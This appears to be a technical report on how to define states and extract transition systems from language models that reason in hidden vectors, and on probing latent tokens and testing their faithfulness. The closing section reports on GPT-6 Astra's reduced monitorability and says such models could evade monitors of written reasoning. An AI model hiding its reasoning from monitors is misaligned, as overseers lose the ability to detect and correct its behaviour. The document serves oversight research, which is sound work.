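This often produced short programs for networks that handled longer inputs than they had trained on, including a program that counts brackets to a limited depth. It failed on networks that couldn't handle longer inputs, which are the ones an overseer would have the most reason to examine. Even when extraction succeeds, the program may differ from its network on up to a tenth of inputs.

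## Defining the state of a model that reasons in hidden vectors

A latent reasoning model resembles a recurrent network, but each step can use more than the vector that the previous step produced. Before dividing vectors into regions, anyone extracting a state machine has to define the full state, what counts as an input symbol and as a step, and when a run ends.

### The step equations

In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. Let x be the prompt, including this marker, and let z_k be the k-th latent token. Then

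z_k = F(x, z_1, …, z_(k−1))

where F runs the whole transformer over the sequence and returns the last hidden state at the final position. That vector becomes the next input. Hao and colleagues tried ending the run with a trained classifier and after a fixed number of latent tokens. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used a fixed number, which was six for grade-school maths problems.

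*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network G between steps:

z_k = G(F(x, z_1, …, z_(k−1)))

The main difference is in training, where the same model solves each problem twice, once with written steps and once with six latent tokens. Training then makes the hidden states of the two runs more similar in every layer at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". With GPT-2 as the base model, this gave 43.7 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, against 44.1 per cent with written steps and 34.1 per cent for Coconut. Individual latent tokens have no target, so z_3 need not correspond to the third written step. Coconut doesn't require such a correspondence either, because it trains latent tokens to help predict the remaining text.

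Recurrent depth works differently. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that computes

e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

Here P is a pair of layers that encodes the text, R is a block of four layers that the model repeats r times, and C is a final pair of layers that produces probabilities for the next token. Each s_i contains one vector of 5,280 numbers for every token. During training, r varied at random, with an average of about 32, and the user can choose it afterwards.

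| | Coconut | CODI | Recurrent depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | The prompt and all latent tokens so far | The same | The vectors at every position, and the encoded prompt |
| Input symbol | None during latent steps | None during latent steps | None, but the block rereads the encoded prompt in every loop |
| One step | A pass through the whole model | A pass through the whole model and G | A pass through the repeated block |
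| End of the run | A fixed number of steps, or a classifier | Six steps, then an inserted marker | A chosen number of loops |

None of the three reads a new symbol during a latent step, so the prompt is the only input, and it determines where the run starts. Coconut and CODI also use no randomness, so each prompt has exactly one trajectory. A proof about a recurrent network has to cover strings of any length, whereas a proof here has to cover an enormous number of prompts, though the latent part of each run may last only six steps.

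Some designs also make the step number part of the state. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), the repeated block receives a vector that identifies the current loop, so the same s can lead to different successors at loop 3 and loop 7. Geiping and colleagues tried a version of this and found that their models then couldn't run for more loops than they had in training.

### The latest latent token is only part of the state

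Suppose two word problems with different prices lead Coconut to the same z_3, which encodes "multiply next". At the fourth step the model can still attend to the prices in the prompt, so the two runs diverge. The problem of identical vectors therefore recurs, because the two copies of z_3 need different states but any partition of the latent tokens puts them in the same one.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every position, which later steps can use, so each position adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. After a prompt of 50 tokens and five latent tokens, the model has stored 55 × 18,432 = 1,013,760 numbers. The sixth latent token, which is the next input, adds 768. Recording only this latest latent token therefore captures less than a thousandth of the numbers that the next step can use.

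Most of the million numbers are redundant, since the model computed them all from the 50 prompt tokens and the six latent tokens, which hold 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. The prompt and the step number alone are enough to reconstruct them, because the run is deterministic. But a machine with one state for every prompt and step is only a list of runs. A useful state leaves out enough detail that many prompts can share it, but keeps whatever affects the next step.

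Recurrent-depth models come closer to the classic notion of state. For a given prompt, s_i depends only on s_(i−1), so the whole array s is a complete state, with 264,000 numbers for a 50-token prompt. The vector at one position isn't a complete state, because attention mixes in vectors from other positions.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard key-value cache has separate entries for every layer in every loop. Huginn at 32 loops would need entries for 132 layer passes, or about 1.4 million numbers per token, though its loops can share a cache to save memory. Huginn starts each new token from fresh noise, so in the basic design information passes from one token to the next only through attention and the text. The recurrence runs through depth, and no single vector travels along the text as one does in an LSTM.

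### Influence that skips steps

The equations show what information a latent step could use, but a trained model may use only part of it. If the model used only the latest latent token, a one-step transition table would still describe it well.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the final answer depends on each latent step. They used Coconut and CODI versions of three language models with up to 4 billion parameters, each taking six latent steps. They replaced one latent token with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, the rate reached about 10 to 20 per cent or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10 per cent. Some steps, often those in the middle, affected the answer more than others, and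 stronger models' answers changed less often.

An all-zero vector probably never occurs in normal use, so some of these changes may be reactions to an unusual input. The team compared six kinds of replacement on one model, including the average latent token, and found similar patterns across the steps. The rates are low, so on most problems the answer stays the same when any single step is removed.

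Li and colleagues measured how each step affects later ones by changing step t and reading out the model's probabilities for the correct answer at a later step s. They did the same for models that write their reasoning, treating each stretch of text as a step. In written reasoning, at least 60 per cent of the total influence went to the next step, compared with the 33 per cent expected if influence were spread evenly over the 15 pairs of steps. Influence in the latent models was much less local. In Coconut, early steps often had their strongest effect on the last step, while the pattern in CODI varied more between models.

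Written reasoning therefore behaves nearly like a chain. This agrees with the finding that a GPT-2-style model trained to write its states depended almost entirely on the latest one. Latent reasoning seems to have longer-range connections, but the experiment doesn't fully establish that they bypass the steps in between. Changing step 1 also changes steps 2 to 5, so the effect at step 6 includes any influence passed through those steps. A pure chain could produce the same pattern if the readout didn't detect the change until the end. A stricter test would change step 1, hold step 2 at its original value, and check whether step 3 still changes. If it does, step 3 must use step 1 directly.

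### Repairing the transition table

Suppose latent tokens fall into five regions, A to E, and the model produces only two kinds of run, A–C–D and B–C–E, equally often. A one-step table records that C leads to D half the time and to E half the time, so it also allows A–C–E, which never happens. If the rule being checked is that E must never occur after A, a model checker will report a false violation. Keeping only one of the two transitions from C is worse, because it deletes a real run and could hide a real violation.

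Splitting C helps if the vectors in it differ according to where they came from. If the model attends to the first latent token when it computes the third, the vectors in C may be identical, and the table then needs information beyond these vectors.

One fix is to use a longer memory, treating the last few regions together as the state. In the example, the state A–C leads only to D and the state B–C only to E. But the number of possible states grows quickly with the length of the memory. With 20 regions, there are up to 400 states for a memory of two, 8,000 for a memory of three, and 64 million for a memory of all six steps. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so at any one step it can provide data for at most 1,319 of the 8,000 states in a memory of three.

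Another repair is a graph in which each step has its own table and lists the earlier steps it depends on. If step 6 depends only on steps 1 and 5, its table needs 400 rows instead of the 3.2 million required for all five earlier steps. A model checker can handle such a graph by storing each step's region as a variable until no later step depends on it. Li and colleagues' influence measurements could help identify which connections to include. Their diagrams would be a poor guide, though, because they show only the strongest connection out of each step, and omitting a weaker one can make the machine unsound.

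Neither repair accounts for the prompt. An extractor can add relevant facts from the prompt as variables, such as whether the user has approved a payment, or restrict the machine to one family of prompts and state that restriction. To test whether the state is complete enough, the extractor can predict the next region on fresh prompts, first from the proposed state alone and then with older steps or more facts from the prompt added. If the additions improve the prediction, the state is missing useful information. Abdullah X used a check of this kind on the states of small transformers.

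### Looped models that settle

The value of an extraction from a looped model depends on how the model's vectors change as the loops continue. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 loops on 256 maths problems. In three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops), the vectors quickly approached a fixed point, a value that the looped block returns unchanged. In the fourth, Ouro, which was trained with four loops, the vectors kept drifting.

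At a fixed point, the output of the whole block stays the same from one loop to the next, but the layers inside it still produce different vectors. These vectors repeat in a cycle, which could easily mislead an extractor. The converted Llama has six layers in its repeated block, so recording the vector after every layer would produce a ring of six states that reflects only the architecture. Recording once per loop avoids this.

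A one-number model shows why such a system settles:

s_i = 0.5 · s_(i−1) + e

If e is 1 and s starts at 0, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. If e is −1, they approach −2. Each loop halves the distance to the fixed point, wherever s started. In a real model, the number corresponding to this factor of one half is the spectral radius of the linear part of the update, which determines whether applying that part repeatedly eventually shrinks a difference. Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 for the converted Llama. They also trained small models with this number fixed and at most 16 loops. When they ran more than 16 loops, the predictions stayed stable at 0.25 but got worse at 1.

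Settling helps an extractor in some ways. Once the vectors stop changing, further loops make no difference, so a check at that point also covers longer runs. The random starting noise also stops mattering, as Geiping and colleagues intended. If nearby vectors move towards the same fixed point, the region around it is robust to small disturbances, like the regions in Casey's theorem.

But settling can also leave the extracted machine with very little information. In the one-number model, a cut at zero gives two states after the first loop, each with a transition to itself. The state shows only the sign of e, which was already in the prompt. The transition table for the loops doesn't describe how the prompt determines the fixed point, which is the interesting part. If a looped model does reason in steps, an extractor should look for them before the vectors settle. In Huginn, simple classifiers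 trained to read answers from the vectors improved for about the first ten loops and then levelled off. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling is desirable for reasoning or restricts it.

A few tokens never settle. Some orbit, repeating a cycle over several loops, and others keep sliding in one direction. In Huginn, such tokens made up about 0.02 per cent of tokens in the maths problems. With a long system prompt describing the assistant's character, the figure rose to 0.14 per cent, and 2.8 per cent of problems contained at least one. The exact rates depend on thresholds that the team chose by eye. Even so, anyone extracting a state machine who assumes that every token settles will be wrong about some prompts, and the system prompt affects how many.

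### Regimes instead of regions

Another way to get a small machine is to group the ways in which a vector moves. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, did this for written reasoning. They recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence for eight language models, which gave about 40,000 transitions, and fitted the model

h_(t+1) = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + ε_z

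Here z is one of four regimes, V selects 40 directions in the vector space, M_z and b_z describe the typical movement in regime z, and ε_z is random noise. A four-by-four table gives the probability of switching between regimes. On its own, that table is a transition system small enough for a model checker to search almost instantly.

The 40 directions capture only about half of the variance in the vectors. A rare but important behaviour could easily lie in the other half, because a direction can matter even if the vectors vary little along it. The fitted model explained 68 per cent of the variation in the next vector on new data (74 per cent in a separate comparison), against 51 per cent for a single linear rule. It transferred poorly between language models. A version fitted to Llama-2-70B on maths problems explained 73 per cent of the variation for that model but 48 per cent for Mistral-7B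 on the same task.

Regime names such as "answer synthesis" and "failure loop" are interpretations. The noise term is a more basic obstacle to proof. It gives every possible next vector some probability, so the fitted model can assign a bad outcome a low probability but can't rule it out. It may still be useful as a warning system. In a test where misleading prompts pushed two language models towards false beliefs, a version with three regimes predicted whether each model would end up accepting the falsehood, and was correct in 88 per cent of cases for one and 85 per cent for the other.

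### One vector, several candidates

Even a complete state can be hard to label when a single vector holds several candidate next steps in superposition. Suppose a model has to find a route through a network of facts that includes "every dax is a wug" and "every dax is a zug". A written chain of thought has to continue with either wug or zug, but a latent token might represent both and let the next step extend both routes at once, as in a breadth-first search.

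Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut can keep several branches of a search open at once. In one example, they made the model switch to text after one latent token, and it favoured the concept "lempus" with a probability of 0.33. After two latent tokens, it favoured "rorpus", which lay on a different branch, below "grimpus", with a probability of 0.87. They concluded that the first latent token had kept the other branch open. However, the model can also reread the prompt at the second step, so it might have found the other branch there. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues provided a theoretical basis in 2025 by proving that a two-layer transformer can use a superposition of branches to work out efficiently which points in a graph are reachable.

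If the theory describes a trained model, each region has to stand for a set of candidates rather than a single one. Ten candidates can form 1,023 different sets, and 20 can form more than a million. The weight on each candidate may matter too, because a vector that leans towards wug can lead to a different answer from one that leans towards zug. A weighted automaton fits this better than a DFA, but software can prove less about it. If an overseer wants to show that a model never considers paying without approval, labelling each region with its leading candidate would hide the cases where that option came second.

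The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (*The Illusion of Superposition?*, 2026) used vocabulary projection to look for superposition in three kinds of model. They first tested Soft Thinking, a method that feeds an ordinary model a weighted blend of word vectors. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, one word already had nearly all the weight in each blend. Replacing the blend with that word's vector barely changed the model's internal vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and the replacement.

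They then adapted pretrained models to Coconut, using the same kind of route-finding problem as Hao and colleagues. In GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first latent step on problems that needed five steps. Removing the latent tokens from the adapted models lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it through the latent steps.

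Only small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task showed superposition. Their latent tokens gave most weight to the correct next step but kept substantial weight on its neighbours, and accuracy collapsed when the latent tokens were removed. Vector width mattered more than the number of layers. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96 per cent, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72 per cent.

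Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one word. In Pythia, another language model, equal blends of several words stayed mixed through most of the layers, then collapsed towards one word near the end. This collapse grew stronger over pretraining. The evidence is therefore against superposition in pretrained models that developers later adapt, at least on these tasks, but it doesn't rule out candidates stored in a form that vocabulary projection can't detect.

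The choice of readout affects which state the model appears to be in. On yes-or-no questions where repeated runs gave both answers, Li and colleagues found that the model's answer probabilities favoured one answer from early on, while a separate readout of the same latent tokens found support for both until the last step. Labelling states by the model's current answer could therefore merge vectors that still differ in how easily that answer might change.

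## Recovering and testing the steps of latent reasoning

An extractor has to work out what a latent reasoning model's latent tokens contain before naming the model's states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do this for Coconut and CODI with fairly simple tools. They check whether the latent tokens affect the answer, search them for a known solution, and then try to recover a solution without knowing one in advance.

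### Do the latent tokens affect the answer?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and of a Llama model with about a billion. Each version used six latent tokens, and they trained separate models for each task. GSM8K-Aug is an enlarged version of GSM8K with solutions written as equations. PrOntoQA and ProsQA consist of logic puzzles about invented categories, in which a model might have to decide whether Max, who is a vumpus, is wooden.

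They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five tokens and compared the answer with the one the model gives after all six. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table shows how much of its reasoning a model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing.

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99% | 69% | 54% |
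| GPT-2, ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 75% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 55% | 0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models had almost always reached their answer before producing any latent tokens. Replacing every latent token with the average one for its position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on these puzzles, but lowered it by 6 to 32 points on arithmetic. Any steps decoded from the logic models' latent tokens, even plausible ones, are therefore irrelevant to the answer.

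PrOntoQA doesn't require logic, because a solver can get every answer right by always moving to the category with the most onward links. This roughly means counting how often the prompt mentions each category.

Latent models beat models trained to answer immediately on ProsQA (98 per cent against 76 for Coconut on GPT-2), but the latent models had also seen written solutions in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained further models on the same data, each able to answer immediately, after written steps or after latent tokens. In these models, latent tokens no longer gave an advantage on the logic puzzles. On arithmetic, they improved on immediate answers by 5.9 points in one of four models and by less than a point, or not at all, in the others. A model may depend on its latent tokens only because it never learned to answer without them. The tokens can still be worth decoding in such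 a model, so the rest of the procedure uses the original arithmetic models.

### Searching for a known solution

In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the question asks how long she takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The standard solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Vocabulary projection, which lists the words a hidden vector most resembles, shows these numbers in the latent tokens of Coconut on GPT-2.

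| Position | Numbers near the top of the list | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First latent token | 3 and 10 | |
| Second | 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Fourth | 5 and 8 | |
| Fifth | 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Sixth | 30 | |
| Vector after the sixth | 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

A program automates the search by starting from the final answer and working backwards through the known solution. At each position it considers the ten highest-ranked words, and it requires a step's inputs to appear before its result. It ignores plus and times signs because they rarely appear in the projections.

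If numbers from the question also counted as available inputs, the program found a complete solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. For comparison, it looked for five solutions of the same length taken from other problems, and found at least one of them in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases. (A harder comparison would use wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers.)

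The program found solutions most often in Coconut on GPT-2. Among that model's correct answers, it found the standard solution in 54 per cent and some valid solution in 65 per cent, which rose to 93 per cent when it could take inputs from the question. For the other three models, the rate of valid solutions was 65 to 71 per cent with the question's numbers and only 8 to 17 per cent without them. Those models seem to store the results of steps but not their inputs.

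The search can fail even when the model reasons in an ordinary way. On one problem about crabs, Coconut added three numbers in a single step where the known solutions used two, so the program missed the calculation. The program can also miss numbers that the vocabulary splits into several tokens.

Longer solutions were harder to find. On GPT-2, the rate fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85 to 20 per cent with CODI. Liang and Pan's *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) points to a similar limit. They trained CODI on a task with exactly one valid sequence of small integers per problem. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the intermediate values were present in chains of fewer than three steps, but the middle ones were missing from longer chains. The model also computed the last step while answering, after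 the latent tokens had ended, so a machine built from latent tokens alone would lack that step.

### Building a solution and testing it

An overseer usually doesn't know the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore assume that the highest-ranked whole number at each position is the result of a step. A program finds the ways to calculate that number from two or three others, which can come from the question, from earlier results or from the ranked list at a nearby earlier token. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the result changes as it should if the proposed step is correct.

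Suppose Carmen solves 9 sudoku puzzles instead of 8. If the fifth latent token holds the result of 5 × 8, its top number should change from 40 to 45, and the vector after the sixth token should change from 70 to 75. The second token should still show 30, because the crosswords haven't changed. The published test checks only that the result being examined changes correctly. It would be stricter if it also required unrelated results to stay the same.

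Such changes can distinguish between two formulas that give the same number. In another problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals awarded is ten times what they have together. The third latent token of CODI on Llama shows 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Third token shows |
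|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The program tests each step with three changed questions. It then assembles the steps backwards from the final answer, and a solution passes only if every step in it does. The team ran this on 460 problems in which all the numbers were different and each was a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, a solution passed in 93 per cent of correctly answered problems when each step had to succeed on at least one of its three changed questions, 84 per cent when it had to succeed on at least two, and 67 per cent when it had to succeed on all three. The 67 per cent figure is the one to rely on, because wrong arithmetic can pass the loosest test. In the medals problem, 5 + 22 − 10 is wrong but succeeds on one of the three changed questions.

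Coconut's rates depended heavily on the base model, falling by up to 49 percentage points on Llama, while CODI's changed by no more than 8. Rates were also much lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a missing trace could warn that the answer is wrong. But the lower rates also mean that the method explains less about runs with wrong answers, which an overseer would most like to understand.

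The test requires that each step have a single definite result, that the list of possible operations be short, and that the results differ from one another. It would work poorly on a chain of logical steps whose results are all "true" or "false", because nobody could tell which step produced a given "true". The same problem would arise with an assistant's checks on whether a user has approved a payment.

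Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they aren't claiming that the model uses the solutions they recover. A number can appear in a latent token and change with the question even if the model calculates its answer from the question without using that number. They also note that Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their latent tokens are readable. Models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining might not have readable latent tokens.

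### Other ways to read latent tokens

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, compared latent vectors with the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. They averaged the latent vectors roughly corresponding to each step and trained a linear map to predict, from that average, the hidden state at the end of the written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. When they read the averaged vectors through the model's output layer, the top word was right 38 per cent of the time.

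They conclude that the latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. A linear map alone can't establish this, because both sets of vectors depend on the same question and the map could score well by carrying over only the question's content. A useful control would be to predict the written steps from a vector recorded before the latent reasoning begins.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small transformer to answer questions about CODI's latent tokens without seeing the maths problem. It picked the model's eventual answer from four options 76 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 72 per cent on Llama. A reader without the latent tokens scored 36 and 39 per cent. The transformer also judged whether a given number appeared in the standard solution, with 76 and 74 per cent accuracy, where guessing would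 score 50. A linear classifier did no better than guessing on that task.

The reader can also give a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The size of the set is adjusted on separate problems so that it should contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. On GPT-2, the sets held 1.5 of the four options on average and contained the model's answer 92 per cent of the time. An extractor could similarly give each uncertain state a set of possible labels instead of a single one.

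The same reader was poor at comparing different continuations of one problem. Wang and colleagues added noise to the latent tokens to produce alternative runs. Across problems, the reader ranked a run that would succeed above one that would fail 82 to 86 per cent of the time. Among runs of the same problem, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the chance of success. The scores apparently reflected how easy each problem was for the model, and gave little indication of which latent states would lead to the right answer, a difference that a transition system has to capture.

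### Models trained to translate their own latent tokens

Training can make latent tokens easier to read. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when they increased the number of latent tokens in Coconut to five, accuracy fell to 12.5 per cent, and the tokens became nearly identical and held mostly numbers. They added a second language model, used only in training, that has to write out each reasoning step from the corresponding latent token. This raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent, and CODI's from 42.0 to 42.6.

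Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train a single model to reason in latent tokens and to translate them into text. The model can't see the original question while translating, so everything in the translation has to come from the latent tokens or the model's general knowledge.

Both methods put each step into the latent tokens, but neither forces the model to use those steps, because the model can still read the question when it answers. Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by asking GPT-4o to rate how well the translated reasoning agreed with the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about images, their best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. However, the translated reasoning can agree with an answer that the model reached in some other way. The low score for wrong answers is also a problem,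 since the translation then often fails to explain what the model did.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) uses a different design called FLaRe. One network compresses a written solution into a code of eight vectors, and a decoder learns to turn the code back into equations. A language model then learns to produce such a code for a new question, starting from random noise and refining all eight vectors together, over 20 rounds by default. It answers from the question and the finished code. A state machine built from these rounds would describe how noise turns into a code, because the rounds are not steps of the solution.

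FLaRe's decoded equations gave the right answer on 62.6 per cent of GSM8K problems, while the model's own answer was right on 59.1 per cent, so the two answers differ on at least some problems.

### Does the answer follow the decoded text?

To test whether a model uses its latent reasoning, Ouali and colleagues pair each question with a copy that differs in one number. Suppose a question says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21, but if Ann were 8, it would be 19. The researchers run the model on the altered question, save its latent reasoning, and insert it into a run on the original question. If the model then answers 19 instead of 21, this shows that it followed the inserted reasoning.

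The table gives results for 824 pairs. The "clean pairs" are those in which the model normally solves both questions, so the inserted reasoning should be sound. The last two columns cover only pairs whose change affects an intermediate result.

| Model | Follows, all pairs | Follows, clean pairs | Decoded text shows the twin's values | Shows them, and the answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97% | 100% | | |
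| CODI | 32% | 68% | 25% | 16% |
| Coconut | 7% | 19% | 45% | 6% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 40% | 91% | 81% | 41% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37% | 76% | 82% | 42% |

The Coconut model was the Llama version that Dilgren and Wiegreffe had trained, so this experiment bears directly on their caveat. Its latent tokens showed the twin's values in 45 per cent of pairs, but it gave the twin's answer in only 9 per cent. Most of the values that an extractor could read in this model had little influence on its answer. In CODI, by contrast, the answer often followed the inserted reasoning even when the readout had missed the values. For both models, the readout counted only the top-ranked word at each token, which may explain some of the misses.

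FLaRe's decoded text is a much better guide. When its answer followed the twin, the text showed the twin's values over 90 per cent of the time. Most of its failures came from pairs where the model had already got the twin wrong.

Other interventions also show that the influence of latent vectors varies between models. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) overwrote internal vectors and confirmed that CODI on Llama needs the intermediate results in its latent tokens. In the models Chang and colleagues studied, removing every latent vector changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Inserting the whole latent sequence from another problem changed 2.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when they did the same with written reasoning. They could flip about a quarter of answers by shifting an early latent vector in a direction calculated to favour the correct answer, which shows that the vectors can affect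 answers but does not establish that they normally do.

### Losing the connection during training

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed models through training to see when answers stop depending on the required reasoning. They edited one link in each ProsQA puzzle so that the correct answer switched to the other option, and confirmed the switch with an exact search. This gave 405 pairs of original and edited puzzles. They then counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle also solved the edited one.

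As Coconut's training replaced the second and third written steps with latent tokens in GPT-2, accuracy rose from 73 to 91 per cent, but the share of edits that the model followed fell from 70 to 28 per cent, and it increasingly repeated its original answer. Late in training it scored 97 per cent on edits that left the answer unchanged and 21 per cent on edits that changed it, so the editing itself did not cause the failures. A model that wrote its reasoning followed 73 per cent of the edits, and CODI followed at most 4 per cent.

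Delaying the move to the third latent token by six epochs delayed the fall by the same amount, which is good evidence that replacing written steps causes the fall. Training each latent token to predict the first word-piece of the conclusion it replaced raised the final rate from 10 to 30 per cent without lowering accuracy, but this is still far below the rate for written reasoning.

In arithmetic, by contrast, replacing the model's latent tokens with noise changed more answers as training went on when the model had to produce a number. The effect shrank when a separately trained model chose between two given answers to the same problems. FLaRe's second stage of training, in which the model practises on its own successful solutions, also raised accuracy while the share of clean pairs the model followed fell from 91 to 76 per cent. Someone who has tested a model's latent tokens should therefore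 repeat the test after any further training, and in the answer format that people will use.

### From a tested trace to a transition system

A tested trace describes how a model solved one problem. To combine traces into a transition system, an extractor has to find states that different problems share. Carmen's trace contains the state "30 minutes of crosswords", which doesn't apply to a problem about medals. A shared state would be something like "first result stored", with the number itself held in a variable, so the natural machine is a small program rather than a DFA. Cywiński and colleagues found some regularity of this kind in CODI on Llama, which kept the first two results of three-step problems in its third and fifth latent tokens. Coconut on GPT-2 kept Carmen's first two results in its second and fifth, so each model would need its own states.

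Similar positions don't prove that two problems share a state. A swap test checks this by moving a latent token from one problem to another. If the problems share a state, the model should continue the second problem's calculation using the first problem's number. The twin test is similar, but it covers only matched pairs that differ in one number, and it moves all the latent tokens at once.

A trace also covers only the path the model took. The changed questions used to test it cover only similar paths, because they alter the numbers but not the structure of the problem. For example, if a payment assistant's trace reads "check, approval, payment", it doesn't show what happens when the check fails and the user tries again. Finding that branch requires prompts that lead the model into it, or interventions that put the model there directly.

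The runs that pass the test are also a biased sample. Only 460 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems met the method's requirements. Even if Coconut on GPT-2 had solved all 460, a pass rate of 67 per cent would yield traces for only 308 problems, or 23 per cent of the test set. Wrong answers pass less often, so a machine built from the passing traces would leave out many of the model's mistakes.

Finally, the machine's rules have to predict complete new runs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the solution 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 for the medals problem. We can use those three steps as rules to make a prediction for each changed question, then compare it with what the model did.

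| Change to the question | Rules predict | Model produced |
|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18, 41, 410 | 18, 41, 410 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17, 39, 780 | 17, 39, 780 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16, 38, 380 | 16, 40, 400 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16, 37, 370 | 16, 37, 367 |

The subtraction is right in all four runs, but the rules predict the final answer in only two. The third row suggests that the recovered order of steps may also be wrong. In the original run, 39 ranked first at the second latent token, before 17 appeared at the third. After the change from 5 to 6, the second token showed 40, and the model answered 400. It may have estimated the total early and then relied on that estimate, with the subtraction having little effect on the answer. To describe this model and not just the arithmetic it was meant to learn, a machine would have to predict 400 and 367.

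## Judging an extracted machine as safety evidence

The latent reasoning models discussed so far are research models, most of them small. On 1 September 2026, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The report made it practically important to know whether anyone can check a model's hidden steps, and how to judge a claim to have done so.

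### What is known about Astra

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the report relied on an anonymous source. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much it can compute in sequence before it has to write something down, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited Astra's use of looping to keep its reasoning legible. These replies nearly confirm that Astra uses some looping, but they don't specify how many loops it runs or which layers repeat.

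Critics were not satisfied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

When each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before, a factor of two in depth only doubles the number of steps a model can take without writing them out. But where a transformer can combine steps as a scan does, each extra layer doubles the number of steps covered, so ten layers cover about a thousand steps and twenty cover about a million. Pachocki's figure may therefore limit Astra's silent reasoning less than it seems to, depending on whether the model uses such shortcuts.

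The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with Astra's predecessors. Monitorability here means how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, reproduces the card's finding that in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra controlled its written reasoning as instructed 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, though it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. The company attributes the drop in monitorability to greater capability, not to architecture. The commentary disputes this, partly because the drop was larger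 than past trends would suggest.

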